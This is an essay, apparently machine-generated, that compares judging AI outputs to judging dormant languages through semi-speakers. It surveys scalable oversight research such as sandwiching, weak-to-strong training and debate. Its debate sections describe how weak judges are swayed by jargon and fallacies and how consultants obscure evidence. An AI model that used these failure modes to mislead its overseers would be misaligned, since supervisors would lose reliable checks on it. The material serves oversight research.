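# Checking AI Outputs When No Competent Human Judge Is Left

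## What it means to have no competent judge

People usually check a piece of work by showing it to someone who knows the subject, but sometimes nobody knows it well enough. Linguists have faced this problem for two centuries with languages whose speakers have all died, and the people who build and test AI models are beginning to face it too. Suppose a language model writes a paragraph in Mutsun, a language of central California whose last fluent speaker died in 1930. The words and endings look like Mutsun. A linguist who has spent years with the old field notes finds nothing obviously wrong, and neither do the descendants who are learning the language from those notes. A fluent speaker would have known within seconds whether the paragraph was any good, but nobody alive can tell.

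A *competent judge* is someone who can reliably tell, without help, whether an output in a domain is right. This excludes confident amateurs, who aren't reliable, and readers who depend on a dictionary or a second model's explanation. Such readers may be very useful, but someone else then has to check that the dictionary or explanation is right. A competent judge doesn't need to be able to produce the work. Many people can tell when dialogue sounds wrong even if they could never have written it, and checking a finished sudoku takes only a minute. A model can therefore outperform everyone at a task well before people become unable to judge its results.

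Competent judges can die out, but they can also lose their skill through disuse. A woman who last spoke her first language at nineteen may still recognise its lullabies at eighty but hesitate over every verb. A translator who has only approved machine drafts for ten years could plausibly decline in a similar way. This loss is harder to notice than a death because it has no date, and people may go on feeling sure of their judgements after those judgements have stopped being reliable. Even judges who are alive and in practice may be unable to check a model's work once its abilities exceed theirs.

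### Dormant languages and what their speakers left

A *dormant language* has no fluent speakers left, but it has records and usually a community that claims it. The sleep metaphor comes from the linguist Wesley Leonard. Pérez Báez and Spence, in *Current perspectives on awakening languages*, prefer it to "dead" or "extinct" because some of these languages have come back into use. As late as the 1990s, when the Miami people began work on their language, Myaamia, even most people who cared about such projects assumed that a language without speakers could not be revived. In a later worldwide survey of revitalisation projects, about one in five of the 245 responses described work on a dormant language, covering 33 languages in all. Roughly half of the known cases are in the United States and Canada and a third are in Australia. Manx and Cornish are among the oldest cases. Only Hebrew has gained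 millions of first-language speakers, and it had stayed in use for prayer and scholarship.

A *revived language* is one that people have brought back into use after learning it from records. The learners have nobody to imitate, so they start with word lists, prayer books, a linguist's notebooks and occasionally a recording. The Wampanoag of Massachusetts, for example, had a Bible translation and many legal documents. Learners work out the pronunciation from the spelling and the grammar from the example sentences. They coin words for things the old speakers never had to mention and, if all goes well, teach the language to children.

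Most of the sentences in those notebooks came from a competent judge. *Lost competence* is skill that people once had and that no living person now has in full. It differs from other cases because some of the former judges' verdicts survive. Pérez Báez and Spence say awakening has reopened, for linguists, the question of how what past speakers knew relates to what the documents show. Notebooks mostly preserve what speakers said and seldom include sentences that a speaker heard and rejected, which are exactly what someone marking new Mutsun would want. If a form never appears in the notes, it may have been wrong, or nobody may have asked about it, and it is too late to find out which.

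### How models learn from judges

Human judgement enters an AI model at two points, when developers train it and when they test it. A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then improve it by reinforcement learning: the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write the quantity that training tries to raise as

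J(θ) = E[R(q, a)]

Here q is a question, a is an answer drawn from the model with parameters θ, R is the reward, and E is the average over many questions and answers. The formula doesn't specify where R comes from. In the simplest case, a person reads and scores every answer. People are slow, so developers collect human preferences and train a second network, a *reward model*, to predict them, or they give a language model written criteria for scoring the answers. In mathematics and programming, they can often avoid relying on opinion by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the code against tests.

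An incompetent judge can train a model towards the wrong goal, because the training calculation uses the judge's scores whether or not they are right. In one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a judge gives two of four Mutsun paragraphs 1 and the other two 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The advantages are then +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training pushes the model towards the first pair. If a judge admits to seeing no difference and gives all four the same score, every advantage has a numerator of zero, so the model learns nothing and no harm is done. But a judge who wrongly believes they can tell good Mutsun from bad might give 1 to the two paragraphs that sound most like hymns. The advantages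 are again +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training makes the model's writing sound more like hymns, whether or not its Mutsun improves.

Testing has relied on people in much the same way. Huyen writes in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that, until recently, experts were the ultimate judges of many models. Usually they did the judging in advance. Fraud analysts, for example, label a set of transactions as fraudulent or honest, and developers compare the model's answers with the labels. A labelled test set is therefore a record of past human judgments, much like a box of field notes. Even the case for using AI models as judges depends on human judges. Huyen cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. That is decent evidence for using AI judges on everyday chat, but nobody could run the same experiment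 on fluent Mutsun, because there are no competent human raters to compare the model with.

### Where models stand against experts

In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao compared working with OpenAI's new o1 model to working with "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". Huyen recalls people joking afterwards about who would evaluate future models if it already took one of the best mathematicians alive to evaluate o1.

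The evaluation nonprofit METR measures progress since then with a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on the kinds of work that could speed up AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found that the models' abilities were rising fast and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of press coverage of METR's work, reports that the time horizon on the plot was doubling every four months before this update. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and the time horizon kept growing exponentially on work that a machine can check.

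Results are more mixed where no automatic check exists. Newsroom America reports that models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evidence on designing new AI evaluations is not quite consistent. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, yet METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found uneven progress. The three measures that showed a speed-up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to verify automatically and reinforcement learning can therefore use a reliable reward.

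Models are probably weaker at judgement, but part of the gap could come from how judgement is measured. If human ratings set the standard in a test of philosophical arguments, a model that judged arguments better than the raters would lose marks when it correctly disagreed with them.

The human timings behind METR's time horizons are also sparse for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier version of the task set, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them; it estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the numbers to allow for failed attempts, small samples and tasks at which no human had succeeded. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain than the doubling time, because a systematic error as large as the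 ordinary spread between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found from 228 tasks and 26 models that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Better human data would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost over a million dollars.

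These results are about doing, though, and most of the tasks behind the headline figures come with a check. They show how fast models are gaining as workers. Whether people can still mark the work is a separate question, and it bites first where there is nothing to run. Yang and colleagues expect that as tasks approach or pass expert difficulty, evaluators may themselves need a model's help to find the errors, and an evaluator who needs help is no longer a competent judge. (*Scalable oversight* is the name for methods by which weaker judges supervise stronger systems anyway.)

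Past that point, we are dealing with *never-held competence*, meaning skill that a model has or may have but that no human ever had. Without a judge, it is hard to tell whether the model has the skill or only imitates it well. There are no past human verdicts to consult, because nobody could assess these problems. People did judge easier problems nearby, and a model's record on those is useful evidence, but it is unclear how far that evidence applies to harder ones.

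Disagreement between a model and a human is also less informative when the human isn't a competent judge. A model whose Mutsun conflicts with a sentence from a fluent speaker is almost certainly wrong, but if a model conflicts with the best living expert on a problem beyond that expert's ability, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which of them is wrong.

### What makes an answer right

What makes an answer right depends on the field. In a language, the speakers decide. English speakers accept "the red house" and reject "the house red", and there is no deeper fact about English that they could have missed. The standard is blurry at the edges, since one speaker can slip and two villages can differ, but a whole community cannot be wrong about its own grammar in the way that a whole profession was wrong about bloodletting. In medicine, the patient recovers or doesn't, whatever the doctors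 think. Similarly, a gap in a proof is there whether or not anyone has noticed it.

Losing every competent judge therefore has different effects in language and in mathematics. When the last speaker of a language dies, no one is left with the authority to rule on new cases. We can still ask what those speakers would have accepted, but that is a historical question, and if the language revives, its new community may rule differently. When the last person who understands some piece of mathematics dies, the right answer does not change, and someone may still reach it by another method.

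The old records also differ in authority. Fluent speakers set the standard for their language, so a sentence one of them left behind is correct unless it contains a slip or a copying error. A dead physician's diagnosis is only evidence of what disease the patient had, because even a physician who was good at recognizing disease could be wrong about it.

Superhuman correctness makes sense mainly where the standard doesn't depend on judges. Mutsun speakers together set the standard for good Mutsun, so a model could not be more correct about it than all of them, though it might predict the community's verdicts better than any one member could, or store more vocabulary than anyone who ever lived. This limits the comparison between dormant languages and superhuman models. Another limit is that in many domains the standard depends only partly on judges, or it is unclear whose judgment sets it.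 The quality of an essay, for example, depends on readers, but it is unclear which readers count and how much thought they should have given it.

### Four hard cases

Speakers set the standard for correct Mutsun, but losing the fluent ones may not be the only reason a Mutsun sentence can't be judged. If the sentence is about charging a telephone, there may be no fact about what the old community would have said. No fluent speaker ever ruled on it, and two of them might well have coined different words. Today's learners can pick a word, and if they all use it, it becomes correct in revived Mutsun but not in the Mutsun of 1900. Anyone who asks a model for "correct Mutsun" has to say which of the two they want.

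Restoring a damaged Greek inscription is a different case, even though the people who routinely read such texts are long dead. When a scholar or a model fills in the missing words, the correct answer is whatever the mason carved. The lost competence would only narrow the choices. An ancient Athenian brought back to life could reject a restoration in bad Greek, but might have to guess between two in perfect Greek, like everybody else.

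A good student could check any single step of a ten-thousand-page proof that nobody can follow as a whole. Because a proof can be valid without anyone understanding it, a computer can check the steps, and people can then have good reason to accept a theorem that none of them understands. If they wanted the proof to help them understand the theorem, they still have no one competent to judge whether it does.

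No one can competently judge a forecast on the day it is made, and in most subjects no one ever could. The forecast can be checked against the outcome on a later date, but one outcome is not enough to judge it by. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the event does not happen, the forecast may still have been good. Only a long run of forecasts shows whether events given a 70% chance happen about seven times in ten. Such a run builds up within months for forecasts of next week's weather, but not for forecasts of a once-in-a-century event, so anyone who has to act on one of those must do so before any score exists.

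## Semi-speakers and others who keep part of a skill

When the last fluent speakers of a language die, they usually leave behind people who know some of it. The American linguist Nancy Dorian was among the first to study such people closely. In 1963 she joined the Linguistic Survey of Scotland, which sent her to record the little-known Gaelic of Brora, Golspie and Embo, three fishing villages in East Sutherland. She surprised Celtic scholars by finding more than 200 speakers there, according to Gaelic.co's *Nancy Dorian's "Greatest Hits"* (2015). Dialect surveys of the time looked for fluent old men who had never moved away. Dorian also recorded younger people whose Gaelic was weak or nearly gone, according to Argenter's *En memòria de Nancy C. Dorian (1936-2024)* (2026).

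In 1973 Dorian coined the term *semi-speaker* for someone who learned a dying language imperfectly and speaks it with gaps and outside influence. The semi-speakers of East Sutherland hardly used their Gaelic, but they knew enough about how to behave in a Gaelic conversation that their elders still counted them as members of the group. Most of those she tested had spoken much better Gaelic as small children, and a few had spoken almost nothing else until they started school, so their gaps included things they had lost as well as things they had never learned.

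### Which parts of the grammar lasted

Gaelic marks much of its grammar by softening the first consonant of a word, which linguists call *lenition*. Only the first sound distinguishes *a chridhe* ("his heart") from *a cridhe* ("her heart"). Lenition also marks the past tense. In a 1977 study, Dorian had eight fluent speakers and seven semi-speakers translate sentences, and counted how often they left out lenition where the grammar required it. Thirteen items called for a lenited past tense, which gave the semi-speakers 91 chances in total. They produced 85 past tenses, of which nine, or about one in ten, lacked lenition. The six missing answers also matter, because semi-speakers often used another word or construction and so never had to form the one Dorian was testing.

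Verbs were also well preserved in her earlier work, and Mondon (2015) summarises her explanation in *Small-Language Fates and Prospects*, a review of her collected papers. Gaelic has no words for "yes" and "no", so people answer a question by repeating its verb, and even small children get constant practice with verb forms. Lenition was less stable where it was less needed, for instance in a passive construction where a pronoun already made the meaning clear.

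English influence doesn't fully explain what the dialect lost and kept. It lost its genitive case, which English has in some form, but kept its vocative, the special form for addressing someone, which English lacks. Argenter suggests that semi-speakers kept the vocative because they spent a lot of time with older women, who used names and endearments more often than the men did.

*Gaelic Language Erosion and Revitalization on the Isle of Skye, Scotland* (Smakman and Smith-Christmas, 2008) adapted Dorian's tests for 23 people, 20 of them from one extended family. The scores are the percentage of items each generation got right, except in the passive row, which shows how often people formed a passive at all.

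| Feature | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurals | 99 | 90 | 64 |
| Past tense | 100 | 81 | 57 |
| Future tense | 92 | 84 | 30 |
| Conditional | 100 | 73 | 18 |
| Possession shown by lenition | 100 | 78 | 17 |
| Forming a passive | 100 | 59 | 30 |

The past tense again outlasted the other tenses. But only five or six people from the third generation took each test, and they were between four and fifteen years old, so some may still have been learning. One of the participants, a fluent speaker, also helped check the answers.

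Skill declines less evenly from the grandparents down than the table might suggest, and fluent speakers are not better at everything. In *Making do with less*, Dorian (1986) found that fully fluent speakers had self-conscious difficulty with five structures, one in the forms of words and four in syntax, while the weakest speakers had less trouble with conjunctions than she expected. One very keen speaker with little Gaelic had worked out unusual ways to get around the gaps. In the Skye family, five of the eight people in the oldest generation used the wrong possessive when asked for "their keys". Smakman and Smith-Christmas infer that this part of the grammar had begun to erode before that generation was born. The "wrong" form may also have become correct in the local Gaelic, since speakers set the standard.

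A reputation for fluency helps somewhat in finding a good judge. In Dorian's other 1977 study, on whether a linguist can recognise a semi-speaker, better speakers could pick out semi-speakers accurately. Villagers said that one man spoke better Gaelic than his sister, and she did replace far more irregular plurals with regular ones. But reputation also depends on other things. Seònaid, an older woman, had lost several structures that others her age kept, yet everyone considered her fluent. She knew the proverbs and family names and told good stories. In Dorian's *Age and speaker skills in receding languages*, age likewise predicts skill fairly well for groups, with striking exceptions among individuals.

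### Understanding without speaking

Semi-speakers understood much more than they could say. In a 1982 paper, Dorian argued that they belonged to the speech community because they followed fluent Gaelic and made remarks that fitted the conversation, even though they hesitated to produce grammatical sentences. In *Speakers and documentation of endangered languages*, Grinevald (2003) describes the same ability in semi-speakers more generally, who greet people properly, give short stock answers and laugh at the jokes.

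But understanding a sentence is easier than knowing whether it is correct. A listener can usually work out who did what from the nouns and the situation, and may never notice a missing lenition, particularly where lenition adds nothing to the meaning. A semi-speaker could therefore tell us that a model's paragraph is about a lost boat, which would be valuable if nobody else could read it, but still miss most of the mistakes.

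A *rememberer* knows less. Grinevald uses the word for people who have lost much of what they once knew of the language, in some cases because violence or ridicule made them stop speaking it. Baglioni and Rigobianco (2024), in *Rethinking Fragmentariness and Reconstruction*, apply it to people who cannot hold a basic conversation but recall scattered words and phrases from their parents and grandparents.

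A *last speaker* is the only person left who speaks a language, however well or badly. Alf Palmer, the last fluent speaker of Warrungu in north-east Australia, taught the language to the Japanese linguist Tasaku Tsunoda in the 1970s and told him to "put it down properly". Years later the Australian Literacy and Numeracy Foundation described Tsunoda as the last living speaker. He had learned Warrungu as an adult, and nobody was left to correct him.

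### One person's habits

If only one speaker is left, nobody can tell that person's habits from the rules of the language. Suppose she always adds a certain ending to the names of fish. The ending may be a rule of the language, a joke in her family, or a mistake that developed during thirty years with no one to talk to. Linguists call this the single-informant problem.

It can arise even where there are plenty of speakers. The linguist Magne Oftedal based his 1956 grammar of a Hebridean dialect on a single intelligent and cooperative man. The man's wife had grown up next door to him, but her Gaelic differed from his in several ways. Dorian points out, in a passage that Gaelic.co reprints, that Oftedal noted this in an early footnote and never mentioned her Gaelic again. In East Sutherland, Dorian found a great deal of variation among people from the same small villages, much of which followed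 neither age nor skill. One reviewer took it as a symptom of a dying dialect. Dorian came to disagree, partly because older people whose stronger language was Gaelic varied as well. A grammar that accurately described any one of them would have misdescribed their neighbours.

### What to ask a partial judge

A rememberer can't mark a page of new prose but may well recognise individual words. A sensible test mixes real words from old records with equally plausible invented ones, because someone who says yes to everything would get a perfect score on real words alone.

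Semi-speakers can also try to reject wrong forms. One child on Skye wrote *boan* as the plural of *bò*, "cow", but Gaelic uses a different word, *crodh*. A semi-speaker who couldn't have produced *crodh* might still notice that *boan* sounds wrong. Ranking is even easier, because the judge only has to say which of two sentences sounds better. The judge doesn't have to decide exactly what counts as correct Gaelic, although the better sentence may still be bad. Ranking also makes guessing easy to detect. If one sentence in each pair is known to be good, a person who guesses will get 15 or more pairs out of 20 right only about 2% of the time.

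Calibrating a partial judge means finding out how often their verdicts are right, and on which questions. Suppose a semi-speaker accepts 90% of good sentences but also 40% of bad ones. Bayes' rule gives the weight of each verdict:

odds that the sentence is good, after the verdict = odds before × P(verdict | good) / P(verdict | bad)

If a sentence is equally likely to be good or bad, a yes from this person multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 and raises the probability to 69%. A no multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.6, or one sixth, and lowers the probability to 14%. This person's rejections are therefore considerably more informative than their approvals. But each person needs a separate test for each structure. If fluent speakers can stumble over five structures and weak ones can do well on conjunctions, a good score on the past tense is weak evidence of how well someone judges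 passives.

The easiest check is to ask a judge the same thing twice. Some forms came up repeatedly in Dorian's translation test, and five of the seven semi-speakers switched between lenited and unlenited versions. Self-correction could not explain all of the switching in four of them. One woman missed the lenition the first time a verb came up and then supplied it every time, so repetition may help a speaker remember a form as well as test whether she knows it. A judge who consistently makes the same mistake will still pass this check.

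Older records can expose a semi-speaker's fixed habits. Baglioni and Rigobianco quote the linguist Sarah Thomason, who thinks it may be impossible to identify a semi-speaker without independent evidence about the language, such as documents from when it was in daily use or a closely related language. Many semi-speakers use set phrases so skilfully that they never hesitate. They also tend to exaggerate the sounds and endings they associate with the language, so a form that looks especially authentic may deserve extra suspicion. Asking semi-speakers to rate themselves or others doesn't help much either, because Grinevald finds that they may overrate or underrate their own skill and misjudge other people's.

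A language changes while people are still speaking it, so a mismatch with old records may be a legitimate change. Related languages can help in such cases. One of Dorian's speakers kept a certain nasal change at the beginning of the word for "house" and nowhere else. If neighbouring dialects make the change regularly, it is more likely a relic of an older rule than a mistake. But a linguist who relies too heavily on those dialects may "correct" something that really was peculiar to the village.

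### Skills fading among people who use AI

Something similar may now be happening to people who hand their work to AI models. The evidence is still thin, but it suggests that people can lose skills they had and fail to learn new ones.

The best-known evidence of loss comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. Doctors still did some examinations without it, and the study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

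That is a worrying result for such a short time, but the study was observational, so the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. Even if the AI system caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their ability to see adenomas and stopped looking as hard. Telling these explanations apart would take a longer study, perhaps one that took the system away again.

In a randomised experiment on learning, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior programmers a task with a Python library that was new to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill that someone checking a model's code needs most. The assisted group finished the task slightly sooner, but the difference could be chance. People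 who asked the assistant for explanations did better on the quiz than those who just let it write the code, though they chose their own approach and may have been more curious to begin with. A single session also can't show whether people catch up over the following months.

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found that people who wrote essays with a language model remembered less of what they wrote and felt less ownership of it. This is weaker evidence of skill loss, because someone can forget an essay and still know how to write one.

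### Comprehension audits

This may matter most in AI research. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. A person can approve work without understanding it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output will probably overwhelm human reviewers long before any single piece is too hard for an expert. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

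They also looked for signs of this in public code from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% on changes without. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that reviewers became lazier, because the rate would fall to about 35% if output rose by 183% and reviewers wrote as many comments as before. The share of changes that got any human review stayed at roughly 80% where there was no sign of AI use. It was much lower, and below 30% by one measure, for accounts that submitted changes in bulk.

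Their proposal, published in October, is to examine the people through a *comprehension audit*. Independent auditors choose a piece of research work, such as an experiment or a change to a training recipe, and study it without telling the team. They then call the team to a meeting at short notice, where it has to explain for perhaps ninety minutes what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. The team may use AI tools to display the work but not to answer questions. For each important aspect, at least one person must have understood it when the team approved the work. If nobody did, the team fails, and the company must pause any release that depends on the work until someone has filled that gap in understanding. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

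Auditors can't examine everything, so the scheme relies on sampling. If a fraction f of a company's projects would fail, the chance that n random audits catch at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance. If f is 5%, they give only about 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Random audits are therefore good at detecting widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss one team that no longer understands a crucial system. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors also look for warning signs, such as a drop in the time people spend inspecting a model's work.

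Several details of the audit would suit a linguist interviewing a possible semi-speaker. Auditors depart from their agenda to see whether someone who answers fluently can also handle an unexpected question. If an expert leaves, those who build on that person's work must show within a set period, about two months for important systems, that they understand it. This helps a company notice when only one person who understands the work is left. The audit tests for lost competence, so it doesn't require people to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry already knows.

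No AI company has tried the scheme. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access would have a reason to be lenient, and competition could push companies to weaken the audits, which is partly why Bodkin and colleagues would prefer outside mandates. A team might also explain its work well and still be wrong, since the auditors grade understanding, not results. Finding qualified auditors may be the hardest part. They need enough unaided skill to recognise a bad explanation, and if they learned the field with the same AI tools as the people they examine, both groups could have the same gaps.

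## Weaker judges of stronger models

Dorian could measure what semi-speakers missed because East Sutherland still had fluent speakers to compare them with. Scalable oversight researchers depend on the same kind of comparison. They can't measure how well a supervisor (a person or a smaller model) oversees a model on questions nobody can answer, so they choose questions with known answers, hide those answers from the supervisor, and use them afterward to check the supervisor's judgments.

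### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, an experiment on a model that is better at some task than ordinary people but worse than experts. For example, people with no medical training might try to get reliable medical advice from a model. They can question, prompt or retrain it, but they may not ask a doctor or consult the medical literature. They continue until they are convinced the advice is good. Doctors then read the advice and compare it with what the model produces under their own supervision. If the advice is poor, the researchers change the method and start again.

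The doctors represent the missing judges, so they are unavailable during the work and return only to mark it. Researchers hope to find a method that lets non-experts get one task after another right the first time, until nobody needs the doctors to check the answers.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified test of a previously untested idea. Their participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered specialised exam questions. The other answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. The model was an early chat assistant, far weaker than today's. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

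| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than either the model alone or people alone, largely by cross-examining it. Some asked about each possible answer separately and restarted the conversation in between, so that the model's earlier answers couldn't influence its later ones. Others asked for quotations and looked them up.

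But their confidence rose faster than their accuracy. On the exam questions, people working alone were 54% confident on average and 57% right. With the model, they were 80% confident and 75% right. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the four-person vote reached the highest confidence the scale allowed, 99%, and about a fifth of those answers were wrong, which nobody would have had reason to suspect without the answer key.

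The experiment was also easier than real supervision, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which tactics worked. This may not have mattered much, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. Bowman and colleagues dropped the best participant from each of the two groups of five, because both did better alone than the model did. That makes sense for studying judges who lack the skill, but it removed the people the model was least likely to help.

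### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models in place of people. They first trained a small model on correct answers. The small model then labelled new examples, making many mistakes, and they trained a much larger model on those labels, which is called *weak-to-strong training*. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well the large model could have done.

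The large model may not copy the small one's mistakes, because it may have already learned the task in its earlier training on text and need the labels only to identify which task it is. Similarly, a fluent Gaelic speaker who saw an answer key that a learner had filled in badly could probably work out that the test was about plurals, and then do better than the key.

Burns and colleagues measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

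PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The student is the large model trained on faulty labels, and the ceiling is the copy trained on correct ones. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, then PGR is 15/20, or 75%. A student that perfectly imitated its supervisor would have a PGR of zero. Measuring all three scores requires the *ground truth*, the correct answers.

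Results varied widely by task. On 22 standard language tasks, a model from the GPT-4 family recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. On chess puzzles, stronger models recovered above 40% when the two models were close in size, but near zero with the smallest supervisors. Stronger models usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, which is discouraging because reward models do this task.

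Two simple changes helped in some settings but not all. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they differed from the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess, training a chain of models, each a bit larger than the one supervising it, helped.

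The students did pick up some of their supervisors' mistakes, and often got worse as training went on. On language tasks, PGR would have been 15 percentage points higher if training had stopped at the best moment. But identifying that moment requires the correct answers, and Burns and colleagues call stopping there "cheating".

Later theoretical work points to the same two weaknesses. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and concludes that the supervisor has to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and that the student shouldn't train on the supervisor's labels for too long. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Where those assumptions hold, the amount of disagreement gives a minimum for the improvement without an answer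 key. Someone would still have to show that they hold, which includes ruling out that the student disagrees because it is wrong.

### Debate and consultancy

In *debate*, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. The judge may only have to settle the point the debaters end up disputing, rather than solve the whole problem. For example, if one model said that a Mutsun verb had the wrong ending and cited three sentences in the field notes, a learner could check those sentences.

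Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge may question the model. In many studies, researchers assign the model the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three such studies, from 2023 and 2024, in which judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. Where people played the consultant, judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

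*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) discusses two reasons to discount these early results somewhat. First, a consultant who has to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen is an artificially bad adviser, which makes debate look better by comparison. Second, in the most successful experiments, the debaters could quote from the story the questions were about, but the judge couldn't see it. Debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the story, so part of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than weighing it.

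#### Human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test on people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known technologies, such as supersonic airliners and "mirror life". Claude Opus 4.5 made all the arguments. Each person chose between two statements, followed a debate or a consultancy, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the technology in general.

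Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement under debate was statistically significant, but final accuracy was only about eight points above chance. The debate group started ten points lower, so it finished only about nine points ahead, around half the lead that the changes alone would suggest.

Judges' confidence helped indicate whether they were right, which is useful where there is no answer key. After a debate, judgements were 61% accurate overall, but the 28% made with at least 85% confidence were 75% accurate. Pooling several people's verdicts and weighting them by confidence also helped, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the question afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

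Style can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to include professional jargon, padding or logical fallacies, or to make a strong early impression. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The study used only four stories and had too few readers to show which technique caused the shift. In a real debate, both sides could use these techniques, and the effects might partly cancel out.

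Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect than these rewrites did. But training a model to win debates would similarly select for whatever sways the judge.

#### Model judges

Models make less predictable judges than people. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance, and the accuracy of the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to believe something false about the topic, debate made it hold on to the false belief more firmly, and its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. Larger panels of model judges were no more accurate, perhaps because judges of the same kind make the same mistakes.

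Elasky and colleagues have a plausible explanation for when debate helps weaker judges. In their setup, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. They scored the judge on how well it identified both correct and incorrect solutions. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only from the proposer, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic helped when it was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said. It made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge and judges did less checking once it had spoken.

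Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Even if the rule holds, a developer would need an answer key to find out whether a particular critic is better than a particular judge.

Debate also may not suit the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a format in which two consultants settle their differences step by step. This format beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did slightly worse than debate with two stronger judges. It is probably easier for a judge to follow an agreement than to decide who is right in a debate. The danger is that the consultants might agree on something false.

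### How supervision holds up as the gap widens

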